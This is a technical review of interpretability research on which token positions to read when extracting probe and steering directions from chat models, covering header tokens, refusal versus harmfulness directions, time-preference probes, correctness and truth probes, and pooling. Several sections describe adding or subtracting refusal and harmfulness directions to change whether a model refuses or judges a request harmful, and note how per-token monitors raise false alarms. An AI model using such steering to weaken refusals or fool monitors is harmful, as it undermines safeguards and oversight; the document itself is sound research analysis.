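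| Mean difference | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

The attention-guided rule has the best average with every method. The fixed tokens rank in the same order under four methods, but under linear regression the closing marker ranks first. The reversal between fears and moods appears in all five methods, so it isn't specific to the RFM. With the mean difference, for example, the opening marker scored 72.5% on fears and 53.9% on moods, while the closing marker scored 5.9% and 97.1%.

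The choice of token mattered more than the choice of method here. A plain mean difference at the attention-guided tokens reached 74.4%, while RFM, a much more elaborate method, reached at most 61.3% at any fixed token. Under other methods, fixed tokens beat attention-guided ones in a few classes, but by at most 5.6 points (the closing marker on personas, under linear regression).

Davarmanesh and colleagues also applied the attention-guided rule to two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and two Qwen2.5 models, but there they compared kinds of label rather than fixed header tokens. Those results don't show whether the opening marker beats the closing marker outside Llama-3.1-8B.

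### A prefix in only one class

In the contrast used for all these numbers, only one class has a prefix, so the template term doesn't cancel, as the four-part split of the activations showed. The prefix "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." contains an object (marriage), the state of being afraid, and an instruction to play a role. It also makes the prompt about eight tokens longer, which moves the statement and the header to later positions. The direction can pick up any of these differences.

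The attention-guided rule finds a token that works better for steering, but it doesn't distinguish which part of the prefix the token attends to. A header token that attends only to "Personify someone who is" would score as highly as one that attends to "marriage".

An offset shared by all the fear directions could not produce a high score by itself, since GPT-4o scored replies for the particular fear. But because the researchers scale every direction to the same length, a larger shared part would leave a smaller part specific to marriage or bacteria. That would explain the generic horror in the replies from the closing marker. One could test this by averaging the directions for all the fears at each header token and measuring how much of each single direction the average accounts for. If this explanation is right, that share should be larger at the closing marker than at the opening marker.

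Tripling the data from 400 to 1,200 statements barely helped with ordinary labels. The attention-guided average went from 83.0% to 83.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 74.7% to 72.1% in Llama-3.3-70B. More data should have reduced random noise from having too few prompts, so the remaining error in these directions is probably systematic. Davarmanesh and colleagues attribute it to the ordinary labels, which treat every prefixed prompt as containing the concept to the same degree. A constant offset from the prefix would also persist with more data.

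Using the same template for the concept and its baseline avoids the problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports directions for 500 concept words in Gemma3-27B, each from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word. The baseline is the average over 100 other words in the same template, so the wording and most of the length cancel. The cosine between directions for different concepts averaged 0.03, as expected if they have little in common beyond their meanings. For fears, the equivalent would be to give the other class a prefix too, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of spiders."

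### Testing the header tokens for template dependence

The study measures how well steering works under one prompt design, not how stable a direction is when the template changes. The test questions do use a different template, with neither the prefix nor a statement, but this change is the same for all four tokens. The researchers never varied the extraction template, so the opening marker could have the best average and still give the direction that changes most when someone rewords the question.

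Measuring this would require several versions of the extraction template, all used with the same concepts and statements. One version could put the prefix after the statement, another reword the question, and a third add a sentence of padding before the header. These edits all come before the header, so under causal attention they can change the activations at all four tokens. The researcher would extract a direction at each header token and layer for every version, then compute the cosines between directions from different versions. Comparing directions from two random halves of the statements under a single template would show how far sampling noise alone lowers the cosine.

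The researcher would then steer with each direction on the same test questions, at a strength chosen beforehand, because picking the best strength afterwards, as the benchmark does, could hide a loss. For the attention-guided rule, the researcher would also need to record which token is selected under each template. If rewording a question switches the selection from the opening marker to the closing marker, the resulting direction may change a great deal even though the direction at each marker has stayed the same.

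### "The second-last token" in other model families

The closing marker is the second-to-last token of a Llama 3 prompt, so a script may well refer to it as index −2. In another model family, the token at index −2 is of a different kind.

| Prompt format | Header before the reply | Token at index −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | opening marker, "assistant", closing marker, line break | closing marker |
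| Earlier Gemma models | opening marker, "model", line break | "model" |
| Gemma 4 | opening marker, "model" | opening marker |

Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the format for earlier Gemma models, which has no closing marker. The Gemma 4 row follows an example in Google's *Gemma 4 提示格式*, a Chinese-language guide to the newer format. The prompt in that example ends right after "model". Searching for the marker by name is also unreliable, since Meta renamed both header markers in Llama 4.

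The same problem arises with answer tokens. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, wanted the closing parenthesis after an answer letter, as in "(A)". They found it at index −3 in Gemma 3 and Llama-3 but at −2 in Phi-3. Until they set the index separately for each model, they often got a blank padding token or an end-of-sequence marker instead. Printing the token at the chosen index for a few prompts catches such mistakes before they affect any direction.

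## The end of the content compared with the end of the template

A researcher can read a concept from a chat prompt at the last token of the content or at the last token of the template that closes it. Zhao and colleagues got nearly perpendicular directions from these two positions on the same kinds of requests, even though both tokens can attend to the whole content. Their explanation is that the last content token mainly encodes whether a request is harmful, while the last template token mainly encodes whether the model is about to refuse it.

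The experiments used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In their default prompts, only the chat format's markers follow the request, so the last token of the request and the last token of the template are just a few positions apart.

### Requests that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction between these two groups could represent harm or refusal. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless requests that they had refused. A test set called XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, and Llama 3 refused one that asked "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?"

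At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get a centre $\mu_{RH}$, and those of accepted harmless requests to get a centre $\mu_{AH}$. They then scored each remaining request by

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{RH})-\cos(h,\mu_{AH}).$$

A positive score means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful ones. The score equals $\hat h^\top(\hat\mu_{RH}-\hat\mu_{AH})$, where a hat marks a vector scaled to unit length. This is the dot product of $\hat h$ with the direction from $\hat\mu_{AH}$ to $\hat\mu_{RH}$. The direction is computed without the mixed groups, so their scores can show what it captures.

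| Group of requests | Nearer centre at the content-end token | Nearer centre at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the end of the content, requests grouped by whether they were harmful at most layers in all three models. At the final token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused them, starting in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. These results are group averages, and individual requests varied. In Llama 2, for example, many but not all of the accepted harmful requests still had a positive harm score at the end of the content.

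Zhao and colleagues also scored the tokens around the content end and every token of the closing template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. Only the content-end token placed both mixed groups by harm in all three models.

The result at the content end could reflect the style of the requests rather than their harmfulness. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the requests in the accepted harmless centre, while the harmful requests, both refused and accepted, came from collections of harmful prompts. These sources differ in style. For instance, both of the refused XSTest examples in the paper end in a question mark. A token that encoded only style would therefore give the same pattern. Style alone can't explain the result at the final token, where the mixed groups move to the centre that comes from the other kind of source.

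The appendix also describes picking accepted and refused harmful requests separately for each position, so the two columns of the table may not be based on the same harmful requests.

### A question that reverses the reply

The researchers computed a direction at each position as the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. They call the direction from the end of the content the harmfulness direction and the one from the final token the refusal direction. Both come mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, so the labels cannot explain why the directions differ. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1.

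The two directions also differ in other models, though to varying degrees. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The content-end direction still separated the two classes there, by about five standard deviations. *HARC* (2026) compared five model families and found that the directions were most distinct in Llama and Gemma and overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen. *HARC* selected each model's layer with a score computed from the same set of directions, so its cosines may not be typical of other layers.

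Steering with either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The refusal rate therefore can't show whether steering made the model treat the request as harmful or only made it refuse.

Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by adding the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the request and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. More perceived harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should still produce "No".

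| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect on the ordinary reply | Answer to the added question |
|---|---|---|
| none | the model usually complies | "No" |
| harmfulness direction | more refusals | shifts to "Certainly" |
| refusal direction | more refusals | mostly stays "No" |

Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests had the opposite effect, moving the answer towards "No". The researchers found similar results with other wordings of the question, although they had to adapt the wording to each model because some models answered the request instead of the question.

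The comparison in the table is uneven because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template tokens at the end. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added only before the question. A vector added at the end of the prompt can influence the first word of the reply directly, whereas a vector added only to the request can influence it only through the later tokens.

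A follow-up experiment avoids this problem by keeping the steering position fixed. The researchers extracted a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each token around the end of the content, then added each direction to the same tokens, those before the question. The readout position still mattered in Qwen2 and Llama 3, where the direction from the content-end token changed the answer most often.

The final token may still contain information about harm. A vector read at a template token may encode harm in a form that has no effect when added to a request, much as the scenario-end vector of Gao and colleagues barely worked just before the answer. It is safer to conclude that the direction from the end of the content can change the model's judgement of the request, while the direction from the final token mostly changes how the reply begins.

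### From the trailing line break to the last word of a choice

Refusal is something a model does, so it may seem natural that the token before the reply encodes it. Time preference is a less obvious case. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer chat model, represents the difference between near and distant outcomes. One experiment in the study seems to favour the end of the content, and another the end of the template.

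Each question in their first dataset has a short-term choice and a long-term choice. For example, a question about organisational focus has "Firefighting and troubleshooting" as the short-term choice and "Culture-building and capability development" as the long-term one. To train a probe, the researchers put the question and only one of its choices into the chat template. The label is whether that choice is short-term or long-term.

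The readout was first taken at index −1, the line break token after the word "assistant" in the chat header. It was then moved to the last token of the choice.

| Measure | Trailing line break | Last token of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | about 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of the mean difference | 2.62 | 30.30 |

The gain in accuracy is small in absolute terms. The researchers held out a fifth of their 300 pairs, which gives 120 test prompts. An accuracy of 99.2% therefore means one error, and 93% means about eight if the earlier test used the same split. Both figures are also a little optimistic because the researchers report the best of 36 layers.

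A probe could still classify about 93% of the prompts from the line break, so the activations there were not noise, although the researchers describe the earlier vector as "essentially normalized noise". The tenfold change in length is also less informative than it looks, because length is a poor measure of signal when the tokens differ. The choices end in many different words, so activations at the last word vary widely for reasons unrelated to time. The means of two random groups would therefore be further apart there too. For two random groups of 300 vectors, the expected distance between the means is about 8% of a typical vector's distance from the overall mean. Judging the signal would require dividing each length by the spread at its token.

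The greater length doesn't make steering stronger either, because the researchers scaled the vector to length 1 before using it. They don't compare the steering effects of the old and new vectors alongside these figures, so the improvement is clearest for the probe.

### What the model is about to choose

The second experiment used longer prompts that require the model to make a decision, such as choosing between 20,000 dollars in 6 months and 500,000 dollars in 10 years. Most prompts also include a deadline, from one second to several centuries, by which the investment should pay off. Each prompt ends with instructions for stating the choice. The label is now the option the model picks after reading the prompt.

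Rios-Sialer and colleagues collected activations from 4,588 such prompts and applied principal component analysis at each position. At the end-of-turn marker, the first template token after the user's message, the prompts were ordered by deadline, and those that led to a short-term choice overlapped heavily with those that led to a long-term one. The two groups drew apart over the next three tokens (a line break, an opening marker and "assistant") and were clearly separate at "assistant".

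The probe improved when the readout moved back from the end of the template, but the model's own preference, which is a different label, became clearest near that end.

| | Probe on a single choice | Analysis of the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Content | a question and one choice | two options and usually a deadline |
| Label | the kind of choice in the text | the option the model picks |
| Clearest position among those compared | last token of the choice | "assistant", near the end of the template |
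| What the position appears to capture | what the text says | what the model is about to do |

In the first experiment, the prompt doesn't require a choice. By the end of the header, the model is preparing a reply to a question and a statement, and the first words of that reply need not depend on whether the statement was short-term. In the second experiment, every prompt contains both kinds of option, so the model has to compare them to make its decision, and the result must be available where the reply starts. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between harm and refusal, where the end of the content represents the content and the end of the template represents the response that the model is preparing.

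The evidence for when the decision forms is weaker than the evidence that the two labels differ. Principal component analysis ignores the labels. On the short choices, its first two components did not separate the classes, even though a probe separated them almost perfectly. The overlap at the end-of-turn marker could likewise hide a decision that a probe would find. Rios-Sialer and colleagues state that these plots are descriptive and come without formal tests.

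They also found that the preference is already separable at layer 0 when they read the line break after "assistant". This separation more likely comes from some feature of the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the length of the deadline, than from a finished decision. In the first layer, the line break can only draw on earlier tokens that no layer has processed yet, so the model can't have compared two investments by then. A late token can thus separate responses before the model has prepared any response, because the prompts differ.

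Interventions give better evidence. The researchers used a pair of prompts that differed only in a sentence setting an 8-month deadline. The model picked the 6-month option with that sentence and the 10-year option without it. They then copied activations from the run with the deadline into the run without it, at the last token before the chosen letter. At layer 20, this restored about a tenth of the preference for the 6-month option, but by layer 24 it restored nearly all of it. Across 71 pairs, the attention step at layer 24 had the largest effect of any component.

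In the same pair, replacing activations disrupted the original choice most at the deadline, whereas copying activations restored it most near the start of the reply. This fits a model that represents the deadline where it appears in the text and retrieves it later to make a choice, but the evidence comes from one pair.

A direct test would use mixed groups like those of Zhao and colleagues. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have suitable material from a separate experiment with deadlines of one to five years. Only the 6-month option could pay in time, yet the model picked the 10-year option in 47% to 53% of cases. Researchers could train one probe on the deadline and another on the choice, at both positions, and check which label each position follows when the two disagree. They would also have to balance the order of the options, because order strongly affected the model's choices in that experiment.

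### Whether the last word explains the gain

The content-end readout may do better only because the last word of the content is informative. The activation at a token encodes that token, so a probe could learn which final words tend to go with each class. In the example about organisational focus, the short-term choice ends in "troubleshooting" and the long-term one in "development". In another of the study's datasets, which uses explicit time expressions, one pair ends in "quarter" and "years". The trailing line break is the same in every prompt, so its identity gives the probe no such cue.

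The layer-by-layer accuracy suggests that wording matters. The probe was already about 80% accurate at layer 0, where guessing would give 50%. Early layers have had little chance to combine words into a meaning, so much of that 80% probably comes from individual words. Accuracy passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at layer 26, which shows that later processing adds something. But the gap between the two readouts is only about 6 points, and final words could account for a gap of that size.

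Two controls in the study don't settle the question.

- Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. This shows that the real probes did not succeed by fitting random labels, but a link between final words and classes would also disappear when the labels are shuffled.
- A probe trained on choices without time words still scored above 95% on the choices with explicit time expressions. This counts against a probe that memorised a few particular words. However, the transfer accuracy followed the original accuracy closely at every layer, including the earliest ones. Related words have similar vectors, so some of the transfer could come from kinds of words that both datasets share.

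The researchers had two language models check the pairs for matching length, grammar and vocabulary. Matching the final word was not one of the listed criteria.

A simple fix would be to end every choice with a full stop and read the activation at that token. Both classes would then share the same readout token, as the true and false statements about Paris do. Earlier words could still affect the activation through attention, but the final word would no longer contribute its own vector directly. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the choice of final word would not explain the gain. If it fell to about 93%, that explanation would look much stronger.

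Harm directions have the same problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, an instruction's final token explained how far the instruction lay along a harm direction. This doesn't mean that Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction represents only punctuation, because we wouldn't expect a vector for question marks to make a model call a harmless request harmful. But the direction could still mix harm with typical instruction endings, and successful steering would not reveal this.

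Content-end directions also seem to depend more on subject matter. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each of several categories of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A refusal can take much the same form whatever the request is about, whereas the last token of a request still reflects its topic. Moving the readout to the content end may therefore make the direction depend less on the template and more on the examples.

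### When more text follows the content

If a researcher adds "Answer in one sentence." after the content, the direction read at the last content token stays the same, because the causal mask keeps that token from attending to later ones. The direction can support a claim about the text up to that token, for instance that the text contains a harmful request or describes a long-term plan, but it can't show how the model will respond to the added instruction.

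The final token can attend to the instruction, so a direction taken from it can support a claim about the response the model is preparing, but only for the template in use. That response may depend on the content, the added text or both. Even small differences in position matter, as the comparison of the four header tokens showed.

The reply-inversion test shows what can go wrong when a researcher keeps using an old direction after the prompt changes. Zhao and colleagues extracted the refusal and harmfulness directions from prompts without the added question, then used them on prompts with it. The question changed the meaning of "No" from the start of a refusal to a judgement that the request was harmless. The refusal direction still pushed the answer towards "No", much as late directions in Gao and colleagues' experiments still pushed it towards an old option letter. The harmfulness direction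 moved the answer to "Certainly", in line with the new meaning.

Neither study extracted its directions again under a second template, so neither reports a cosine similarity between final-token directions from different templates. The best evidence for that position is still the rotation that Poulis and colleagues measured after adding a question and an answer cue.

The content-end direction can still influence a response. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the mean difference at the last token of the choice in layer 26 and added it at every token, which worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, the average log-probability per token of long-term answers, minus that of short-term answers, rose from 0.17 to 1.39. Part of this increase could come from a general preference for words that sound long-term. The scores for longer replies can't rule this out, because the judge model also looked for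 explicit time-related keywords. Steering with a content direction shows that the model can use the direction, but it doesn't show that the model already had the corresponding preference.

A script can also pick the wrong token as the end of the content. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the token just before the last end-of-turn marker, which works when the choice is the last thing in the user's message. If the template adds an instruction inside that message, the same rule returns the end of the instruction. In the chat template around "Paris is the capital of France.", it would pick the full stop after "Answer with a letter" instead of the one after "France". Printing the token wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both tokens are full stops. The script has to record where the content ends before it adds the rest of the template.

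## Answer token, last token or average over the span

A researcher who writes the prompt can record where the content ends, but when the model writes the answer, the answer's position varies from reply to reply. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and then go on for several sentences. The last token of that reply may be far from "Hartford", and an average over the reply mixes the activations for the answer with those for the rest of the text.

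Researchers have compared these readouts for three kinds of label: truth (whether a given statement is true), correctness (whether the model's own answer is right) and sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative).

### Finding the answer inside a reply

Earlier probes for correctness mostly read the last token of the reply or the last token of the prompt. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) proposed reading the *exact answer tokens* instead. These are the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. In the reply about Connecticut, they are the tokens of "Hartford".

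The researchers used this definition only for manual checks. To find the tokens automatically, they proceeded as follows:

1. If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, find the answer with simple rules.
2. Otherwise, search the reply for the reference answer.
3. If the reference answer isn't there, ask Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy the short answer out of the reply. Try up to five times, and accept the result only if it occurs in the reply word for word.
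4. If this also fails, drop the question.

In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, four models each successfully extracted the answers from their own replies in 95% to 99% of cases.

On open questions, this procedure finds right answers by text search, but a language model has to extract the wrong ones. If the two methods place the answer's boundaries differently, a probe could learn that difference instead of whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues could have used the language model for every reply, but chose the mixed procedure for efficiency.

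They then trained a separate logistic probe for each readout position and used validation data to choose its layer. The experiments covered ten datasets and two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, each with and without instruction tuning. The table gives the AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models on four of the datasets. The Winobias task is to identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to, and the IMDB task is to classify a film review as positive or negative.

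| Model and dataset | End of question | Last answer token | Token after the answer | Last token of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
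| Llama 3, maths | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Across all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the last answer token beat the last token of the reply in 38, by 0.09 on average. The two exceptions are small losses on questions about film roles. The gain also appears on IMDB, which has a fixed set of answers, so the mixed extraction procedure can't explain all of it.

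The IMDB label here is whether the model classified the review correctly. A probe for correctness has to separate a correct "positive" answer from an incorrect one, so the review's sentiment alone isn't enough.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes worked fairly well right after the question, then got worse as the reply went on, and worked best at the answer. They improved again near the end of the reply but did not work as well as at the answer. Middle and later layers usually gave the best results.

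The vector at the end of the question is computed before the model writes anything, so it is the same for a right and a wrong answer sampled from the same prompt. It can only help predict how likely the model is to answer correctly.

As with the last word of a choice, the identity of the answer word could help the probe, for instance if a model tends to be wrong when it says "designer". Probing the next token, often a comma or full stop, gave nearly the same AUROC on most datasets. On Winobias the AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 lower at the next token, and word identity may account for some of that difference, since the same professions presumably recur in that dataset.

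Even with a better readout position, Orgad and colleagues did not find a direction for correctness in general. When they tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, it rarely did better than a score computed from the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall. The datasets differ in both task and prompt, so we can't infer from these failures how much changing the prompt alone would hurt performance.

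### Signals that depend on the question

Judging whether "Columbia" is correct normally requires knowing that the question was about the capital of South Carolina. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that probes often use this information but seem not to need it for some answers.

Using 12 models and four question-answering datasets, one study blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. It called an example *question-anchored* if the probe's verdict changed and *answer-anchored* if it stayed the same.

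Sorting examples this way guarantees some gap between the groups, since one group consists of the examples whose verdicts changed. An example close to the probe's threshold could also be classed as question-anchored only because any disturbance would change its verdict. Two further interventions are therefore more convincing.

In one test, Luo and colleagues replaced the question's key words with those from another question, using only examples that the model had answered correctly. If the question is now about France, "Columbia" is no longer a correct answer, and a good probe should change its prediction. The prediction changed much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones, and more often than when they replaced random words. In the other test, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions changed substantially for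 question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

It is less clear what the probe uses in the second group. The reply may repeat the question before giving the answer, as in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", so a probe at "Hartford" doesn't need the original question. Or the probe may use differences in wording between guesses and known facts. The answer-anchored examples had lower accuracy and involved less well-known entities, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

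The paper doesn't test a question whose words were merely put in a different order. The distinction does lead to different predictions for several kinds of change, assuming that the probe stays fixed and reads the same answer token:

| Change to the question | Question-anchored signal | Answer-anchored signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, but still before the answer | should survive, though the score may shift | should barely change | prediction only |
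| Moved behind the answer | lost at the answer token | should barely change | follows from the answer-only experiment |
| Asks about something else | should change the verdict | keeps the old verdict, now wrong | the word-replacement experiment |

The second row needs no new experiment, since the answer token can't attend to a question placed after it. The last token could still combine the question and the answer, so here it would have information that the answer token lacks.

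The third row is another case of stability that doesn't help, because an answer-anchored probe also misses a change in what was asked.

Luo and colleagues predicted from the activations which group an example belongs to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93. They used these predictions to adjust how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question during detection. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, this raised the correctness probe's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. So even at a fixed token and layer, the amount of question information that reaches the token affects how well the probe works.

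### Verdicts on unfinished statements

For truth labels, the text is usually a short statement, and most probes read its last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that it is unjustified to assume this token holds all the information about whether the statement is true. The model may compute whether "Boston is in the US." is true at "US" without passing all of this information on to the full stop. In other statements, the informative token may be somewhere else, so its position isn't known in advance.

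When probes trained on the last token of a statement were applied to every token, they also gave confident outputs on words such as "the", "city" and "of", which came before the statement contained any claim. A monitor that applies a last-token direction to each token of a text would therefore raise many meaningless alarms.

The probe's confident scores at other positions are weaker evidence against reading the last token. A linear probe returns a number for any vector, including vectors from positions it wasn't trained on. Activations at "the" differ from those at a full stop for many reasons, and some of these differences will lie along the probe's direction. The scores show that the direction doesn't carry over to other positions, but the activation at the full stop could still contain everything needed to judge the complete statement.

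Their alternative, sAwMIL, uses *multiple-instance learning*, in which a label belongs to a group of items instead of a single item. Here the group, called a bag, contains the activations of all the tokens in one statement. A positive bag must contain at least one positive token, and a negative bag must contain none. For a probe that detects true statements, training has three stages:

1. Fit a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to the bags. It looks for the most informative tokens in the true statements and pushes all other tokens to the opposite side of its boundary.
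2. Score every token in the true statements with this classifier. Label a token positive if its score is among the top fraction $\eta$ and it belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim. Label all others negative.
3. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the individual tokens with these new labels.

With 1,000 true statements of eight tokens each and $\eta=0.1$, the method first selects the 800 highest-scoring of the 8,000 tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", it then discards any selected tokens before "Latvia", because the sentence can't be true or false until that word.

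So the method requires someone to mark the informative position, where the claim becomes complete, in each training statement. This is easy when every statement follows a pattern such as "The city of X is in Y", but much harder for free-form replies, which raise the extraction problem again.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also add a third class, for statements that the model has no basis to call true or false. They made up examples such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A two-class probe has to put these on one side or the other. They train one sAwMIL probe for each class, combine the three scores into probabilities, and then apply *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels $C(x)$ such that

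$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set indicates a statement unlike the others. The guarantee assumes that new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration statements, so it may not hold if the template changes.

The study tested 16 open models on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. Common linear probes did not yield a reliable direction that transferred well, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The results also indicate that the models do not encode false as the opposite of true, and that they have a separate signal for statements that are neither.

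These findings don't isolate the effect of readout position, because sAwMIL differs from a standard probe in the tokens it reads, its classifier, its number of classes and its calibration. Comparing sAwMIL with a version that reads only the last token but is otherwise identical would show how much of any improvement comes from reading more tokens.

### Pooling over the answer or the review

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with two ways of pooling several tokens. They used instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and applied no chat template. For truth, the input was a question from TruthfulQA followed by a true or false answer, in the form "Q: … A: …". For sentiment, it was the first 120 words of a Yelp review. Both inputs ended with the labelled text.

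The directions come from a family that runs between the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ and a probe adjusted for the variation within each class:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A large $\lambda$ gives back the mean difference, while a smaller one adjusts more strongly for variation within classes. With this adjustment, the best directions at the last token reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

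Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$ and $T$ the last token. The three readouts were:

- **Last token.** Estimate $w$ from the activations at the last token and score a text by $w^\top h_T$.
- **Max pooling.** Keep the same $w$ from the last token, but score every token and take $\max_t w^\top h_t$.
- **Mean pooling.** Average the activations over the tokens, estimate a new direction $\bar w$ from these averages, and score a text by $\bar w^\top\bar h$.

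The researchers pooled the answer tokens for truth and the whole review for sentiment, excluding special tokens. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each readout on one set of held-out examples and compared the readouts on another. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Label and model | Last token, AUROC | Max pooling, difference | Mean pooling, difference |
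|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truth, Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. Six of those eight were against max pooling, which applies a direction estimated only at the last token to other positions. The same mismatch produces confident classifications of "the" and "city". Sadeghi and Becker therefore warn that their result doesn't count against directions estimated from all token positions, which they did not try, so it doesn't contradict sAwMIL.

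Max pooling can also hide the difference between a true answer and a false one. Suppose the last token of the true answer scores 2 and that of the false answer scores 0, but both answers contain an earlier word that scores 3. The maximum is then 3 for both.

The comparison with mean pooling is fairer because it estimates a new direction. Here the last token beats averaging by at most 0.016 for truth and has no advantage for sentiment. The researchers suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review, so averaging does no harm.

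A simple model shows how large the effect of averaging could have been. Suppose each of $n$ tokens has independent noise of the same size. If only the last token carries the signal, averaging divides the signal by $n$ but the noise only by $\sqrt n$, so the separation between the classes falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If every token carries the full signal, the separation grows by a factor of $\sqrt n$ instead. For a nine-token answer with an AUROC of 0.957 at the last token, averaging would lower the AUROC to about 0.72 in the first case. In Llama, it fell only to 0.941.

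Activations across much of the answer, not just at its end, therefore seem to carry information about the truth label. Some of this information may come from wording. If false answers in TruthfulQA tend to use different phrases from true ones, an average can capture that difference from many tokens. The difference in wording could also help an answer-anchored probe, which also works without the question.

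The pooling comparison used one layer per model, a little before the middle of the network. At the last token, the AUROC for truth and sentiment varied by no more than 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth upwards, so the last-token results would probably be similar at other layers. The best layer for averaging over the span could differ.

### How far the answer is from the end

Orgad and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy at the last token, whereas Sadeghi and Becker did best there, probably mainly because the last token's distance from the answer differs between inputs. A TruthfulQA input ends with the answer, so its last token is the answer token or close to it. A free-form reply can continue long after the answer, in which case the last token also encodes the end of an unrelated sentence. A short statement such as "Boston is in the US." is close to the TruthfulQA case, with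 only a full stop after the decisive word.

For Mistral-7B, one of the models without instruction tuning, positions counted from the answer and from the end of the reply seem to overlap on IMDB. The prompt contained one worked example to make the model use the allowed labels. The AUROC was 0.95 at both the answer token and the second-to-last token of the reply, and 0.85 at both the token after the answer and the last token. The error estimates match too, so it looks as though just one token followed the answer in these replies. Reading that token instead of the answer lowered the AUROC by 0.10.

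Distance alone doesn't determine the loss, though. In the model's maths replies, reading at the token after the answer worked nearly as well as reading at the answer itself, 0.95 against 0.96. The identity of the extra token probably matters too, as the results for the four chat-header tokens suggested.

Part of the difference comes from what the label measures. TruthfulQA supplies the answer and the label marks whether it is true, so the model doesn't generate anything. With correctness labels, the model has written the answer itself, so a probe can also use signs of the model's uncertainty during writing. These signs may be strongest at the answer and fade in later tokens.

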